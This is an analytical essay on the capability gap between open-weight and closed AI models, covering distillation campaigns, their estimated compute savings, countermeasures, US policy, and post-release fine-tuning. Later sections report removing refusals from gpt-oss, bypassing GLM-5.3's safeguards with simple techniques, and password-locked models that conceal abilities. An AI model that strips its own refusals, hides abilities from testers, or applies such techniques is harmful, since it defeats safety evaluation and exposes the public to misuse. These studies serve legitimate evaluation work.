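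The gap grows in the 17-benchmark analysis partly because of where the trend starts. The gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1 only four months after o1-preview, and almost any later measurement will show a wider one. SCSP's reading of Epoch AI's chart also has the score difference growing from that month to November. AISI's comparison instead starts with models from January to September 2025. The 17-benchmark analysis also seems to stop before GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, which are among the strongest open releases of 2026. Its result is therefore compatible with AISI's if the gap widened during 2025 and narrowed again in mid-2026.

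All of these gaps are backward-looking, and the closed frontier has been speeding up. It rose by about nine ECI points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159 in April. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174 by November 11, a gain of 15 points in less than seven months. Some of that gain could come from a change in how Epoch AI estimates the index, described in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026). If the acceleration is real, open developers who advanced at the frontier's earlier pace would need more than a year to cover those 15 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro's short lag of 93 days suggests that open developers have sped up as well. But on December 3 the model scored 337 on the Progress Index, against 368 for Fable 5.2, and its lag does not predict how long open models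 will take to close that difference.

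## How much of the catching up distillation explains

Nobody has measured how much of Kimi's or GLM's ability came from closed models. Researchers have measured what distillation does for smaller student models, and Epoch AI has used some of those results to estimate how much computing power distillation could save a company trying to catch up. The estimated gain is several months, but the exact number depends heavily on assumptions that nobody can yet check.

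### The 2023 imitation study

In early 2023, several groups fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the models nearly matched ChatGPT. Vicuna's developers claimed it had 90% of the quality of ChatGPT and Google's Bard. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested whether such gains were real. They trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations, most of which users had posted online.

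About 70 crowd workers compared answers without knowing which model had written them, and judged roughly 70% of the imitation model's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. But training on the conversations didn't improve the model on any of the tests with known answers, which covered exam questions, facts from Wikipedia and programming, and it sometimes made the model worse. Scores improved with a larger base model but not with more conversations. When asked about a technical topic, one imitation model copied the structure of ChatGPT's answer, including the list and the closing summary, but got the substance completely wrong.

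Narrow copying worked much better. The researchers had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers like those in the Wikipedia test. A model fine-tuned on them improved sharply on that test and came close to ChatGPT's accuracy. The campaigns against Claude also targeted particular skills, such as coding with tools, so this result is probably a better guide to them than the failure of broad imitation.

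Gudibande and colleagues concluded that matching ChatGPT broadly would take an "unwieldy" amount of data or better base models. Open developers now have both. The lowest estimate of the amount of text in Anthropic's February disclosure is a thousand times the size of the study's largest dataset, and open base models are much better than they were in 2023. Developers also now seek long worked reasoning, which the 2023 conversations lacked. The study is therefore weak evidence of how much a modern student model can learn, but it is still a good warning against judging a copy by how it sounds.

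### What R1's outputs did for smaller models

DeepSeek provided more recent evidence in January 2025, when it fine-tuned smaller open-weight models on text from R1. It used 800,000 examples. At about 5,000 tokens each, that comes to some 4 billion tokens, according to Anson Ho, who wrote *Keeping up with the GPTs* for Epoch AI. Ho gives these scores for R1 and the versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 that learned from it:

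| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

MATH and AIME both consist of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA consists of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token. R1 has 671 billion parameters in total, so the difference in size between it and the 32-billion-parameter student is much larger than the table shows.

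That student came within three points of R1 on MATH and within ten on GPQA. The smallest student kept most of R1's score on MATH but did little better on GPQA than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Ho would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad abilities. This limit matters less for the largest open models, such as Kimi K3, which have ample capacity to learn what a teacher can offer.

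The table shows how close the students came to R1, but not how much of their performance came from distillation. DeepSeek ran one experiment that helps estimate this. It trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with large-scale reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, without R1's examples. That model scored 47.0% on AIME, while the distilled one scored 72.6%. For a student this far behind its teacher, distillation worked much better than reinforcement learning alone. The experiment doesn't show how much a student would gain from a teacher only slightly better than itself, which is closer to the position of the best open models.

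Ho's essay describes these students as products of distillation in the strict sense, with access to R1's probabilities, but DeepSeek's own paper describes supervised fine-tuning on text, which is also possible with a closed teacher. However, R1's text included its full reasoning, while closed services mostly return summaries. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) reports a controlled comparison in which students learned coding and defensive security tasks from either a teacher's exact reasoning or high-level summaries, followed by a little reinforcement learning. The students trained on the exact reasoning did better, according to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026). OpenAI has an interest in showing that its hidden reasoning is worth protecting, but the result is unsurprising. It also suggests that the Qwen results overstate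 what a developer could get from Claude's or GPT's visible answers alone.

The benefit of distillation also depends on how much computing power is used to train the student. *Distillation Scaling Laws*, a 2025 study, compared distillation with ordinary training across many model sizes. When a teacher already existed, distillation produced better students, but only up to a certain amount of computing power, which was higher for larger students. Beyond that amount, ordinary training was as good or better. If the same holds for training on closed models' text, a developer should gain less from a teacher as it uses more computing power for training, unless its models grow as well.

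### Why counting tokens says little

The companies accused of distilling Claude appear to have collected far more text than DeepSeek used on the Qwen models.

| Text | Estimated tokens |
|---|---|
| Largest dataset in the 2023 imitation study | 0.15 billion |
| Google's disclosed campaign against Gemini | 1–2.5 billion |
| R1 examples used on the Qwen models | about 4 billion |
| Supervised fine-tuning data for Olmo 3 | 20 billion |
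| MiniMax's exchanges with Claude | about 100 billion |
| All three campaigns in Anthropic's February disclosure | 150–400 billion |

The figures for the campaigns are rough because Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges but did not publish their length. Lambert, in Interconnects, assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, and Ho assumes 10,000 for MiniMax. By Lambert's assumption, the later campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba-linked operators would total about 290 to 720 billion tokens. Anthropic also didn't say whether the February traffic came through its API, its chat app or Claude Code, and a short chat reply uses far fewer tokens than a long coding session.

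CNAS writes that even a third of the February total would exceed R1's fine-tuning dataset "by orders of magnitude". By its own figures, the ratio is only between 8 and 21. (Its figure of 6.4 billion tokens for that dataset and Ho's 4 billion seem to describe the same 800,000 examples, with different assumptions about their length.)

Even an exact count would be a poor measure of distillation's effect. Lambert says in Interconnects that most distillation uses many tokens to process and refine data a developer already has, and yields only a few good training tokens. A developer might therefore buy 100 billion tokens and train on a small part of them, but that part could still be very valuable, as the 4 billion tokens from R1 were.

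The prompts matter as well. Lambert writes in a later post that typical fine-tuning datasets contain around a million prompts and that finding good ones is now often the hardest part. A developer that sends Claude a million easy questions gets a lot of text with little training value. The stage of training also matters, and Beren considers distillation especially helpful early, between pre-training and fine-tuning or even during pre-training.

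Some text from a teacher model may arrive too late to have much effect. Claude Fable 5, which US security agencies name as a source of training data for Kimi K3, had been public for only a few weeks when Moonshot announced that model. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect as a teacher on Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2, because supervised fine-tuning is the first step in a long process that also includes filtering, further data generation and reinforcement learning. Moonshot could have added the data late, as MiniMax's quick change of teacher suggests some companies try to do, but it would have had little time to make good use of it.

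The disclosed totals also leave out whatever the American companies failed to detect. The totals do show that the accused companies could get plenty of text. Lambert says that expanding Olmo 3's 20 billion tokens tenfold would be very reasonable, so a large developer could use 200 billion.

### A several-fold saving against a tenfold disadvantage

Computing power is a more useful scale, because it lets us compare how much distillation helps a developer with the disadvantage the developer has to overcome. Ho considers a company with a tenth of its rival's computing power. The ratio between China and the US is similar. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage at about nine to one.

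Ho first compares the computing power used for the distilled Qwen models with the pre-training that models would need to reach the same scores without distillation. Distillation reduced the computing power needed by a factor of several on GPQA and by a factor of hundreds or more on MATH. Ho is right to find this difference suspicious, because a small model can learn a method for competition problems from examples, but GPQA also requires a lot of scientific knowledge. Someone who looked only at MATH would conclude that distillation could make up a tenfold disadvantage in computing power many times over.

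He therefore looks for cases in which a model kept about 95% of its performance across a broad range of tests. One example is Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, which beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. For models of the same size, the computing power used in training is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so Olmo 3 needed about a sixth as much.

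But distillation was only one part of the recipe, so Ho treats six as an upper bound on its contribution in that case. It might save someone else more. The comparison also leaves out the computing resources the Olmo team used to produce the synthetic data. According to Interconnects, these included cloud credits and millions of hours of processor time on the Frontier supercomputer.

Ho's other example is OpenAI's "mini" models, which are distilled from its larger ones. Their speed suggests that they have several times fewer parameters. When people compared answers from GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, they preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time. This probably overstates the smaller model's ability, given how easily style impressed the crowd workers in 2023. Ho also notes that mini models do worse on tests that need a lot of factual knowledge. Unlike an outsider, OpenAI has full access to the teacher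 models.

Ho tentatively concludes from this evidence that distillation can reduce the computing power a company needs several-fold across a broad range of skills, though probably not tenfold. The reduction can be much larger for one narrow skill. Lambert gives the example of CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American labs are far ahead. A developer with nothing of its own in that field could collect a frontier model's solutions and use them for a first round of fine-tuning.

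Comparing DeepSeek's R1 with OpenAI's o1 cannot separate the effect of distillation from that of reinforcement learning, even if the estimates of the computation used to train them are right. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about $4 \times 10^{24}$ arithmetic operations to train R1, and Ho gives a speculative figure ten times as high for o1, which R1 nearly matched on some benchmarks. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of having extracted o1's reasoning, so distillation might explain the whole tenfold difference. But DeepSeek had also shown with R1-Zero that reinforcement learning alone could produce most of the gain in mathematics.

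### Turning a saving into months

A saving in computing power can be converted into time if one knows how fast the leaders are advancing. Suppose that the leaders' effective computing power grows $g$-fold a year. It then takes them $\ln k / \ln g$ years to multiply it by $k$, so a follower that gets a $k$-fold saving from distillation moves forward by

$$\Delta L = 12 \times \frac{\ln k}{\ln g}\ \text{months}$$

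Two growth rates illustrate the range. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. If the leaders' algorithms improve at that rate and the computing power behind each new model stays the same, $g = 6$. If they also quadruple that computing power every year, $g = 24$.

| Saving from distillation | Months gained at $g = 6$ | Months gained at $g = 24$ |
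|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| 3-fold | 7.4 | 4.1 |
| 6-fold | 12.0 | 6.8 |
| 10-fold | 15.4 | 8.7 |

These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the threefold saving for any Chinese model. The same saving equals less time when the leaders are improving faster, because they make the same progress sooner.

It isn't clear which rate is more accurate. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations. That is evidence against a fourfold yearly increase in computing power per model. But if capabilities have been rising quickly without that increase, algorithms may be improving more than sixfold a year, which would raise $g$ again.

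Higher figures exist for a related quantity. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, a post from December 2025, estimates how fast the cost of reaching a level falls once someone has reached it. A commenter on the post converts some of the results into cost reductions of 16- to 26-fold a year. At those rates, a threefold saving would be worth between four and five months. But distillation is one of the reasons catching up gets cheaper, so using these rates in this formula would count part of its effect twice.

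The formula can also be run backwards from the observed gap. If followers are $L$ months behind, the leaders have $g^{L/12}$ times as much effective computing power. Followers with only a tenth of the leaders' actual computing power must then have made up the rest of the difference in other ways, by a factor of

$$m = \frac{10}{g^{L/12}}$$

With Epoch AI's four-month lag for open models and $g = 6$, $m$ is about 5.5. A threefold saving from distillation ($k = 3$) would then account for roughly two thirds of the catching up, measured on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI also finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average. With that lag and $g = 24$, $m$ is only about 1.6. A threefold saving would then more than explain the catching up, and something else must have held the followers back. The published lags and growth rates are therefore compatible with distillation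 explaining most of the catching up. They are equally compatible with a small contribution, because the calculation does not establish that $k$ is three.

The conversion assumes that effective computing power determines capability, and that distillation saves the same proportion of computing power for every skill and every generation of models. The evidence from MATH and GPQA contradicts the assumption about skills. The conversion also leaves out the time training takes. Ho points out that a company that instantly understood a rival's new model would still need perhaps three months for a training run, during which the rival would make further progress.

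The table also ignores what the leaders gain by distilling their own stronger models. If distillation saves the followers a factor of three and the leaders a factor of two, only the ratio of 1.5 narrows the gap, by 2.7 months at $g = 6$ and 1.5 months at $g = 24$. This is probably the most important correction to the table, but there is no public figure for the leaders' saving.

### What a direct measurement would take

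Outsiders cannot run the obvious experiment, which is to train a Chinese company's model twice under identical conditions, once with the distilled data and once without it. According to CNAS, they would need the company's untuned model, its private training data and the distilled text, records of which are scattered across the American companies that served the requests. Even with all of these, CNAS says, the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars today, and Epoch AI projects that such runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

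The answer might also go out of date quickly. A teacher's grading may help much more, or much less, on problems that require 10 million tokens than on problems that require 10,000. Developers also keep changing how they use teachers, so a result for reasoning traces in 2025 might not hold for reinforcement learning tasks written by Claude in 2026.

CNAS's cost estimate seems too pessimistic for a partial answer. If Lambert is right that distillation matters mainly in fine-tuning and the stage just before it, researchers could start from an open base model and repeat only those stages. To the comparison between a student of Claude and a student of an open model, they could add a third copy with no teacher. Repeating this with base models of several sizes would show how much computing power each method needs to reach a given score $s$ on private tests:

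$$k(s) = \frac{C_{\text{without}}(s)}{C_{\text{with}}(s)}$$

This is the $k$ needed to convert to months. The researchers should include what they spent on the teacher's outputs in the cost $C$, and report $k$ separately for each skill. Such an experiment would not measure any benefit from using closed models' text in pre-training. It would also need permission from the closed model's owner, since the providers' terms forbid using their outputs to build competing models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could run it with their own models as teachers, and OpenAI already does similar work, as its comparison of reasoning with summaries shows.

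Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, used a similar design to measure how much better data and better model recipes had each improved training efficiency. They trained models on combinations of recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, then compared the computing power needed for the same results. Better data accounted for a 12-fold gain in efficiency and better model recipes for a 3.7-fold one. The same method could measure how much computing power distillation saves, by comparing datasets with and without a closed model's outputs. But their largest runs used $10^{19}$ operations, and R1 took about 400,000 times as many. A saving measured in such small runs might be considerably smaller or larger for a model like Kimi K3.

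CNAS also suggests studying what Chinese developers say among themselves. It quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, who said that Chinese companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts". Such remarks are good evidence that developers use distillation and that some worry about it, but they don't show how much worse the models would be without it.

### What a model's own words can reveal

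Other people have looked for evidence in the models' outputs. Some Chinese models identify themselves as Claude when asked. Lambert attributes this to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to predict its teacher's text token by token and picks up its recurring phrases. He thinks this is especially likely when developers train on Claude's reasoning.

In a more systematic method, called "slop forensics", researchers look for words and phrases that a model uses unusually often. They compare these across models and draw something like a family tree, in which models that overuse similar words and phrases are close together. According to Ho, the results could mean that DeepSeek switched from synthetic data made with OpenAI's models to data made with Google's Gemini. He isn't sure how much weight to give this, and mentions similar suggestions that Anthropic trained its models on DeepSeek's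 outputs.

A model could resemble Claude even if its developer never used false accounts to collect Claude's outputs. The public web contains a lot of chatbot text, which ends up in everyone's training data. The developer may also have trained on the outputs of an open model that was itself trained on Claude's outputs. Finding no obvious signs of Claude proves little either, because a company that wants to hide its use of Claude can filter out the name "Claude" and the most obvious phrases.

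The larger difficulty is that a model's phrasing is a poor guide to what it learned from another model. Judged by phrasing, the copies in the 2023 study would have seemed closely related to ChatGPT, but they had gained almost nothing from it except its style. A developer that used Claude only to discard bad training examples might have gained a great deal, even if its model never used the words typical of Claude.

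## What would happen if access to closed models were cut

If open developers gain several months from closed models' outputs, cutting off those outputs should widen the gap. But any customer who buys a model's answers can save them and use them as training data. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, concludes that nobody could enforce a ban on distillation, and that stopping the attacks on American companies would "slow, not stop" Chinese progress. Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* attributes that progress to talent, loopholes in export controls and distillation, so even on Anthropic's account a complete cut would remove only one cause. CNAS thinks better detection and heavier penalties could still deter a lot of distillation.

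### What the companies can do

Most closed providers already hide their models' reasoning traces and show summaries instead. This makes it harder for ordinary users to check how a model reached an answer or find where it went wrong. The best evidence that hiding traces makes distillation less effective is OpenAI's comparison, in which student models learned less from summaries than from exact reasoning. But providers can't hide everything. When Claude works on a customer's code, the customer has to receive the commands it runs and the changes it makes, which are much of what a rival would want to learn from.

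Providers can also check who their customers are. Toner told the Senate that many measures against distillation would probably also flag legitimate customers and disrupt normal business. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 25,000 are fraudulent, about as many as Anthropic counted in the Alibaba-linked campaign. A check that catches every fraudulent account but wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag almost 100,000 legitimate accounts, about four for each fraudulent one.

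These checks have helped companies detect large campaigns, but the evidence that they deter anyone is poor. Anthropic exposed three campaigns in February 2026 and says a larger one began in April. Better detection may explain part of the increase. One reseller of American models in China lists the cost of banned accounts among its ordinary operating expenses, according to CNAS. Developers' checks also miss some traffic because cloud companies sell the same models. Amazon promises its cloud customers that it won't share their prompts or the replies with the model's developer. Giving developers access to that traffic would weaken a privacy promise that business customers value.

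A campaign spread over several companies is hard to spot because each company sees only its own part. Sharing warnings would help, and it would have little effect on ordinary users if companies left out the content of their prompts. CNAS suggests that companies exchange hashes, short codes computed from suspicious prompts. Matching hashes would show that two companies faced the same campaign without revealing anyone's text. Technology companies already do this with terrorist material. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has begun to help its members share information, though xAI had not joined by June.

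Companies are slower to share such signals because they aren't sure how far antitrust law and the Stored Communications Act, a federal privacy law, allow it. CNAS wants the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to clarify this, as they did in 2014 for how antitrust law applies to sharing information about cyber threats. Toner also favours sharing warnings, because it helps against other misuse, such as cyberattacks and scams. She worries that a narrow focus on distillation would draw effort away from other threats, including the theft of a model's weights, which would give a rival the whole model. Sharing can reveal campaigns, but there is little public evidence yet that it stops them.

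A developer can keep its strongest model away from distillers by not selling it. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from most customers, but about five months later GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks without human help. This is some evidence that a developer that is behind can give its model a new skill without much access to the model that had it first. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Claude Fable 5 was on public sale for part of that time.

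The US government has restricted access to closed models, though not because of distillation. In June the Commerce Department required export licences for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models after researchers found ways around their safeguards, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026). Lawfare reported in October that Anthropic had to withdraw its two most advanced models on June 12 and restored them on July 1, so customers who had done nothing wrong lost access for 19 days.

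Anthropic said in February that it was also working on ways to make Claude's outputs less useful for distillation without making them worse for customers. A provider might, for example, vary the steps of an explanation so that a reader still gets a correct answer but a student model learns less from it. But a provider that already hides the reasoning can change little except the answer the customer is paying for. If that answer is a program, it is useful to the customer and as training data because it works.

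Fedasiuk objects that making models impossible to distil would protect two or three leading companies at the expense of every other developer. It would also hurt academic researchers, who often distil commercial models for studies that don't compete with anyone. Providers have published little evidence that measures to prevent distillation work on the models they sell.

Chinese models lost ground in one prominent ranking in late 2026, while American companies were tightening access. 祁 (2026), a Chinese AI entrepreneur, reports in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* that Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked twelfth on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index with a score of 47, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. 祁 writes that American companies are now trying to limit the spread of their models' abilities, which forces the companies following them to rely more on their own chips, data and training methods.

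The timing doesn't show that the restrictions caused the drop. Artificial Analysis had changed its tests at the end of October, adding harder tasks and more private questions, and 祁 says the same Kimi model ranked fourth on the previous version. 祁 also suspects that American companies' increasing use of AI to improve their AI contributed to the drop.

### Where US policy stands

The main bill in Congress is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved unanimously on April 22, 2026. It would require the State Department to assess distillation campaigns regularly and publish a list of the organisations behind them. It would also authorise sanctions that freeze those organisations' assets. A committee of government agencies would have to decide whether to add each one to the Entity List, which restricts exports to the foreign organisations on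 it.

The bill had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen was still urging the government to pass it (*The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, 2026). If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. In October, members of both parties proposed a milder measure that relies on guidance from the federal standards agency NIST (Johnson, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026).

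Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions on July 21, saying that officials were finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. Four months later Hansen was still urging the government to put the labs implicated in distillation on the Entity List. Even listing them might not stop an American company from letting them use its models, because the Commerce Department doesn't currently count the use of a model over the internet as an item it controls.

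CNAS therefore wants Congress to pass a second bill, the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department that power. It also wants the president to declare a national emergency, which would let him bar American companies from serving named foreign developers. But a developer that uses false accounts is already evading a ban, so a new ban would matter mainly because of its penalties.

Critics of the Model Theft Act mostly object to how it defines the offence. 何 (2026) explains in the Taiwanese news report *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* that the definition relies heavily on breaches of a provider's terms of service. These private contracts differ between companies and can change often, so a company could alter what counts as an offence by rewriting its terms. The critics want the offence to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. Fedasiuk similarly would punish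 industrial-scale fraud but not distillation itself.

The critics also want explicit protection for open-source development and safety research, and a public summary of the evidence for each name on the list. The request for evidence is sound, because the published counts of accounts and exchanges come from the companies that made the accusations.

Chinese scholars have objected to the whole campaign, which the Fudan University essay on the crackdown calls a double standard. The Fudan researcher Wang Xiang took a more practical view in April, after American companies had begun to cooperate against distillation, and warned against shortcuts. If Chinese developers heed his warning, restrictions could slow them down now but make them less dependent on American models later.

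### Routes that would stay open

Even if the measures worked perfectly and no Chinese developer could query Claude or GPT again, developers could still train on open models that had already been trained on Claude's or GPT's outputs. CNAS cites a Taiwanese researcher, Kai-Shen Huang, who calls this a "distillation cascade".

A cascade spreads existing abilities but adds few new ones. Open models could pass on what they had learned from this year's Claude, but not abilities that first appear in next year's Claude. The leading open developers would probably lose the most from a cut, while those further behind could keep learning from them. Open models might then become closer to one another in ability and fall further behind the closed frontier.

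Developers would also still find text written by closed models, including the newest ones, on the web. This text is worse training data than a targeted distillation campaign yields, because developers can't choose the questions and the text seldom includes the model's reasoning. But people tend to publish the answers that worked, which filters out some of the bad ones.

American open models are a third route. Anyone can download OpenAI's gpt-oss or Amazon's Ergo and use it as a teacher. Some American models may also have abilities that Chinese developers first took from Claude. Fedasiuk says that American frontier labs distil Chinese open-weight models, and Nvidia trained its open Nemotron models largely on the outputs of Chinese open-weight models. They can do this lawfully, without false accounts, because the Chinese companies have published the weights. If those Chinese models were trained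 on Claude's outputs, Nemotron was indirectly trained on them too, and any Chinese developer can now train on Nemotron's outputs. A government that wanted to stop the spread of all abilities obtained through false accounts would have to restrict American open models too.

*Distillation Under TRUST* (Thakker, 2026) proposes a distillation "corridor" between the United States and India to counter the spread of Chinese open models in poorer countries. If Washington adopted the proposal and the Indian developers published their weights, Chinese companies could learn from those models as well, which would give them a new route around a cutoff.

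Some of what closed models can do will probably keep reaching open developers for as long as closed models are on sale. Companies and governments have a better chance of delaying the spread of these capabilities and making them less useful than of stopping it entirely.

Estimates of how far behind a follower would be without any help vary widely. Epoch AI describes a tenfold disadvantage in computing power. If nothing offset it, that would put a follower roughly nine to 15 months behind, by the conversion used earlier for savings from distillation.

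Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives much larger figures, describing a Chinese strategy of smuggling chips and taking American advances to keep the gap to one or two years instead of four or five. These figures are a rough guide at most, because they cover much more than distillation and the measured lag is already shorter than the smaller estimate.

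### The gap if American companies slowed down

These estimates assume that the leading companies keep working at full speed. Some researchers want American companies to slow down deliberately, which they call pacing, to leave more time for work on safety and security. A common objection is that Chinese companies would then overtake them.

tilmanr and Schaeffer argued on December 1, 2026 that today's gap is the wrong quantity for judging this objection. They ask what the gap would look like if US companies slowed down without a deal with China. That depends on how much of China's progress is homegrown, from its own chips, staff and data, and how much comes from the United States.

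An invented example shows why today's gap isn't enough to predict what would happen if access were cut. American models score 100, a follower scores 88, and both have been gaining 2 points a month, so the follower has stayed six months behind. The American companies then slow to half a point a month. The table shows three followers whose records were identical until the slowdown.

| Months after the slowdown | American models | Follower that only copies | Follower that copies, but can gain 1 point a month alone | Follower that gains 2 points a month alone |
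|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 88 | 88 | 88 |
| 6 | 103 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 8 | 104 | 101 | 102 | 104 |
| 12 | 106 | 103 | 106 | 112 |

The follower that only copies stays six months behind the American models. Its gap narrows from 12 points to 3, but it never overtakes them. The fully independent follower draws level after eight months. The one in between, which copies until its own pace is faster, draws level after a year. A follower eventually overtakes if its own pace exceeds the leaders' reduced pace, and today's gap affects only how long that takes.

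The three followers also have the same score for the first six months, because the copiers are still copying progress the American companies made before they slowed down. A government that began a slowdown therefore couldn't tell from the scores which kind of follower it faced until six months had passed. An independent follower would catch up two months later.

If access were cut on the first day, the pure copier would stay at 88, apart from any gains from indirect access. The follower that can gain 1 point a month alone would need 24 months to catch up instead of 12. The independent one would still catch up in eight months. So a cut could greatly delay catch-up during a slowdown, but only if distillation matters as much as its critics say.

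tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation among the US-derived inputs partly because it is comparatively fixable. Smuggled chips would behave differently in a slowdown, because they go on working at the same speed whatever American companies do. A teacher that has nearly stopped improving soon has little left to teach.

*America First* points out that some of the people who oppose an American slowdown because China would overtake also say that Chinese models progress by copying American ones. If they are right about the copying, an American slowdown might slow everyone, even without a treaty. The author calls this speculation and would like someone to measure how much each foreign release depends on public American models.

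The essay also suggests that companies could slow their releases much more than their internal work, which would deprive followers of new models to distill and preserve the American lead. But the strongest models would then keep improving inside the companies, so safety researchers would gain little of the extra time a slowdown is meant to give them.

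## What fine-tuning and better elicitation add after release

Estimates of the gap mostly compare models as their developers released them. People who download an open-weight model can train it further, give it tools or let it run longer, and some will want abilities its developer tried to withhold. If such changes add a lot of capability, a model six months behind on release day could be more dangerous than that lag suggests.

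### Three effects, and which of them benchmarks miss

Someone who modifies a released model can remove its refusals, draw out ability it already has, or give it ability it lacked. A simplified formula keeps these apart. Suppose a model refuses a share $r$ of the questions on a test, and the tester's set-up draws out a fraction $e$ of its underlying ability $a$. Its score is then

$$S = (1-r)\,e\,a$$

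Removing refusals lowers $r$, better elicitation raises $e$, and teaching the model new knowledge or skills raises $a$. A single training run often does more than one of these.

Ordinary benchmarks don't detect the removal of refusals. A mathematics or programming test contains almost nothing that a model would refuse, so an "uncensored" copy scores about the same as the original. On tests of dangerous knowledge, a low score may mean either that the model doesn't know the answer or that it won't give it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, report that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored zero on a set of questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer. After they trained it with rewards for complying, it refused almost nothing, and its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, stayed about the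 same.

Recent Chinese models often have few refusals for fine-tuning to remove. SaferAI, a non-profit, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques never worked on Claude with its safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which sells Claude, but other testers have also met little resistance from these models. Because $r$ is already close to zero, an uncensored copy of GLM-5.2 or GLM-5.3 adds little to what the original will do.

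A benchmark measures only as much of a model's ability as the tester's set-up draws out. To find out how much testers might miss, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to do well only when the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good examples often restored the full ability without the password. A tester who only wrote prompts would have badly underestimated these models. Unlike the researchers, though, someone testing a new open model may not know which hidden skill to look for.

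A release-day score can't reflect abilities that later training adds. The only way to estimate them is to do the training and test the model again.

### OpenAI's attempt to build the worst version of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss-120b as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to estimate the worst an attacker might do with the weights. It assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good reinforcement learning software, relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. It left out self-improvement, the third danger it tracks, because it thought the model was nowhere near capable of it.

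For biology, the researchers trained the model to stop refusing, to practise on biology questions and to use a web browser. They compared it with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with a version of OpenAI's closed o3 that doesn't refuse. OpenAI's own four tests gave these results:

| Test | What the model must do | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against open models |
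|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions on know-how that is hard to find in print | 80% | One point higher | Level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Find errors in laboratory protocols | 54% | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Lower | Level with all three, within noise |
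| TroubleshootingBench | Explain why an experiment from an unpublished protocol failed | 80th percentile of 12 experts with PhDs | Lower | Clearly above all three |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on these, and scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. Across all the biology tests, Wallace and colleagues ranked it below o3 on average.

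The largest gain in biology was on the free-response questions, which the original model had refused to answer. The model's score rose from zero to above the expert baseline. The researchers attribute most of the biology improvement to removing refusals and adding the browser. In terms of the formula, they lowered $r$ and raised $e$, but the evidence that they raised $a$ is much weaker. The model was furthest behind human experts at finding faults in protocols, so they built extra training data for that task, but it still fell short of the experts afterwards. Taking the most common answer from many attempts didn't help either.

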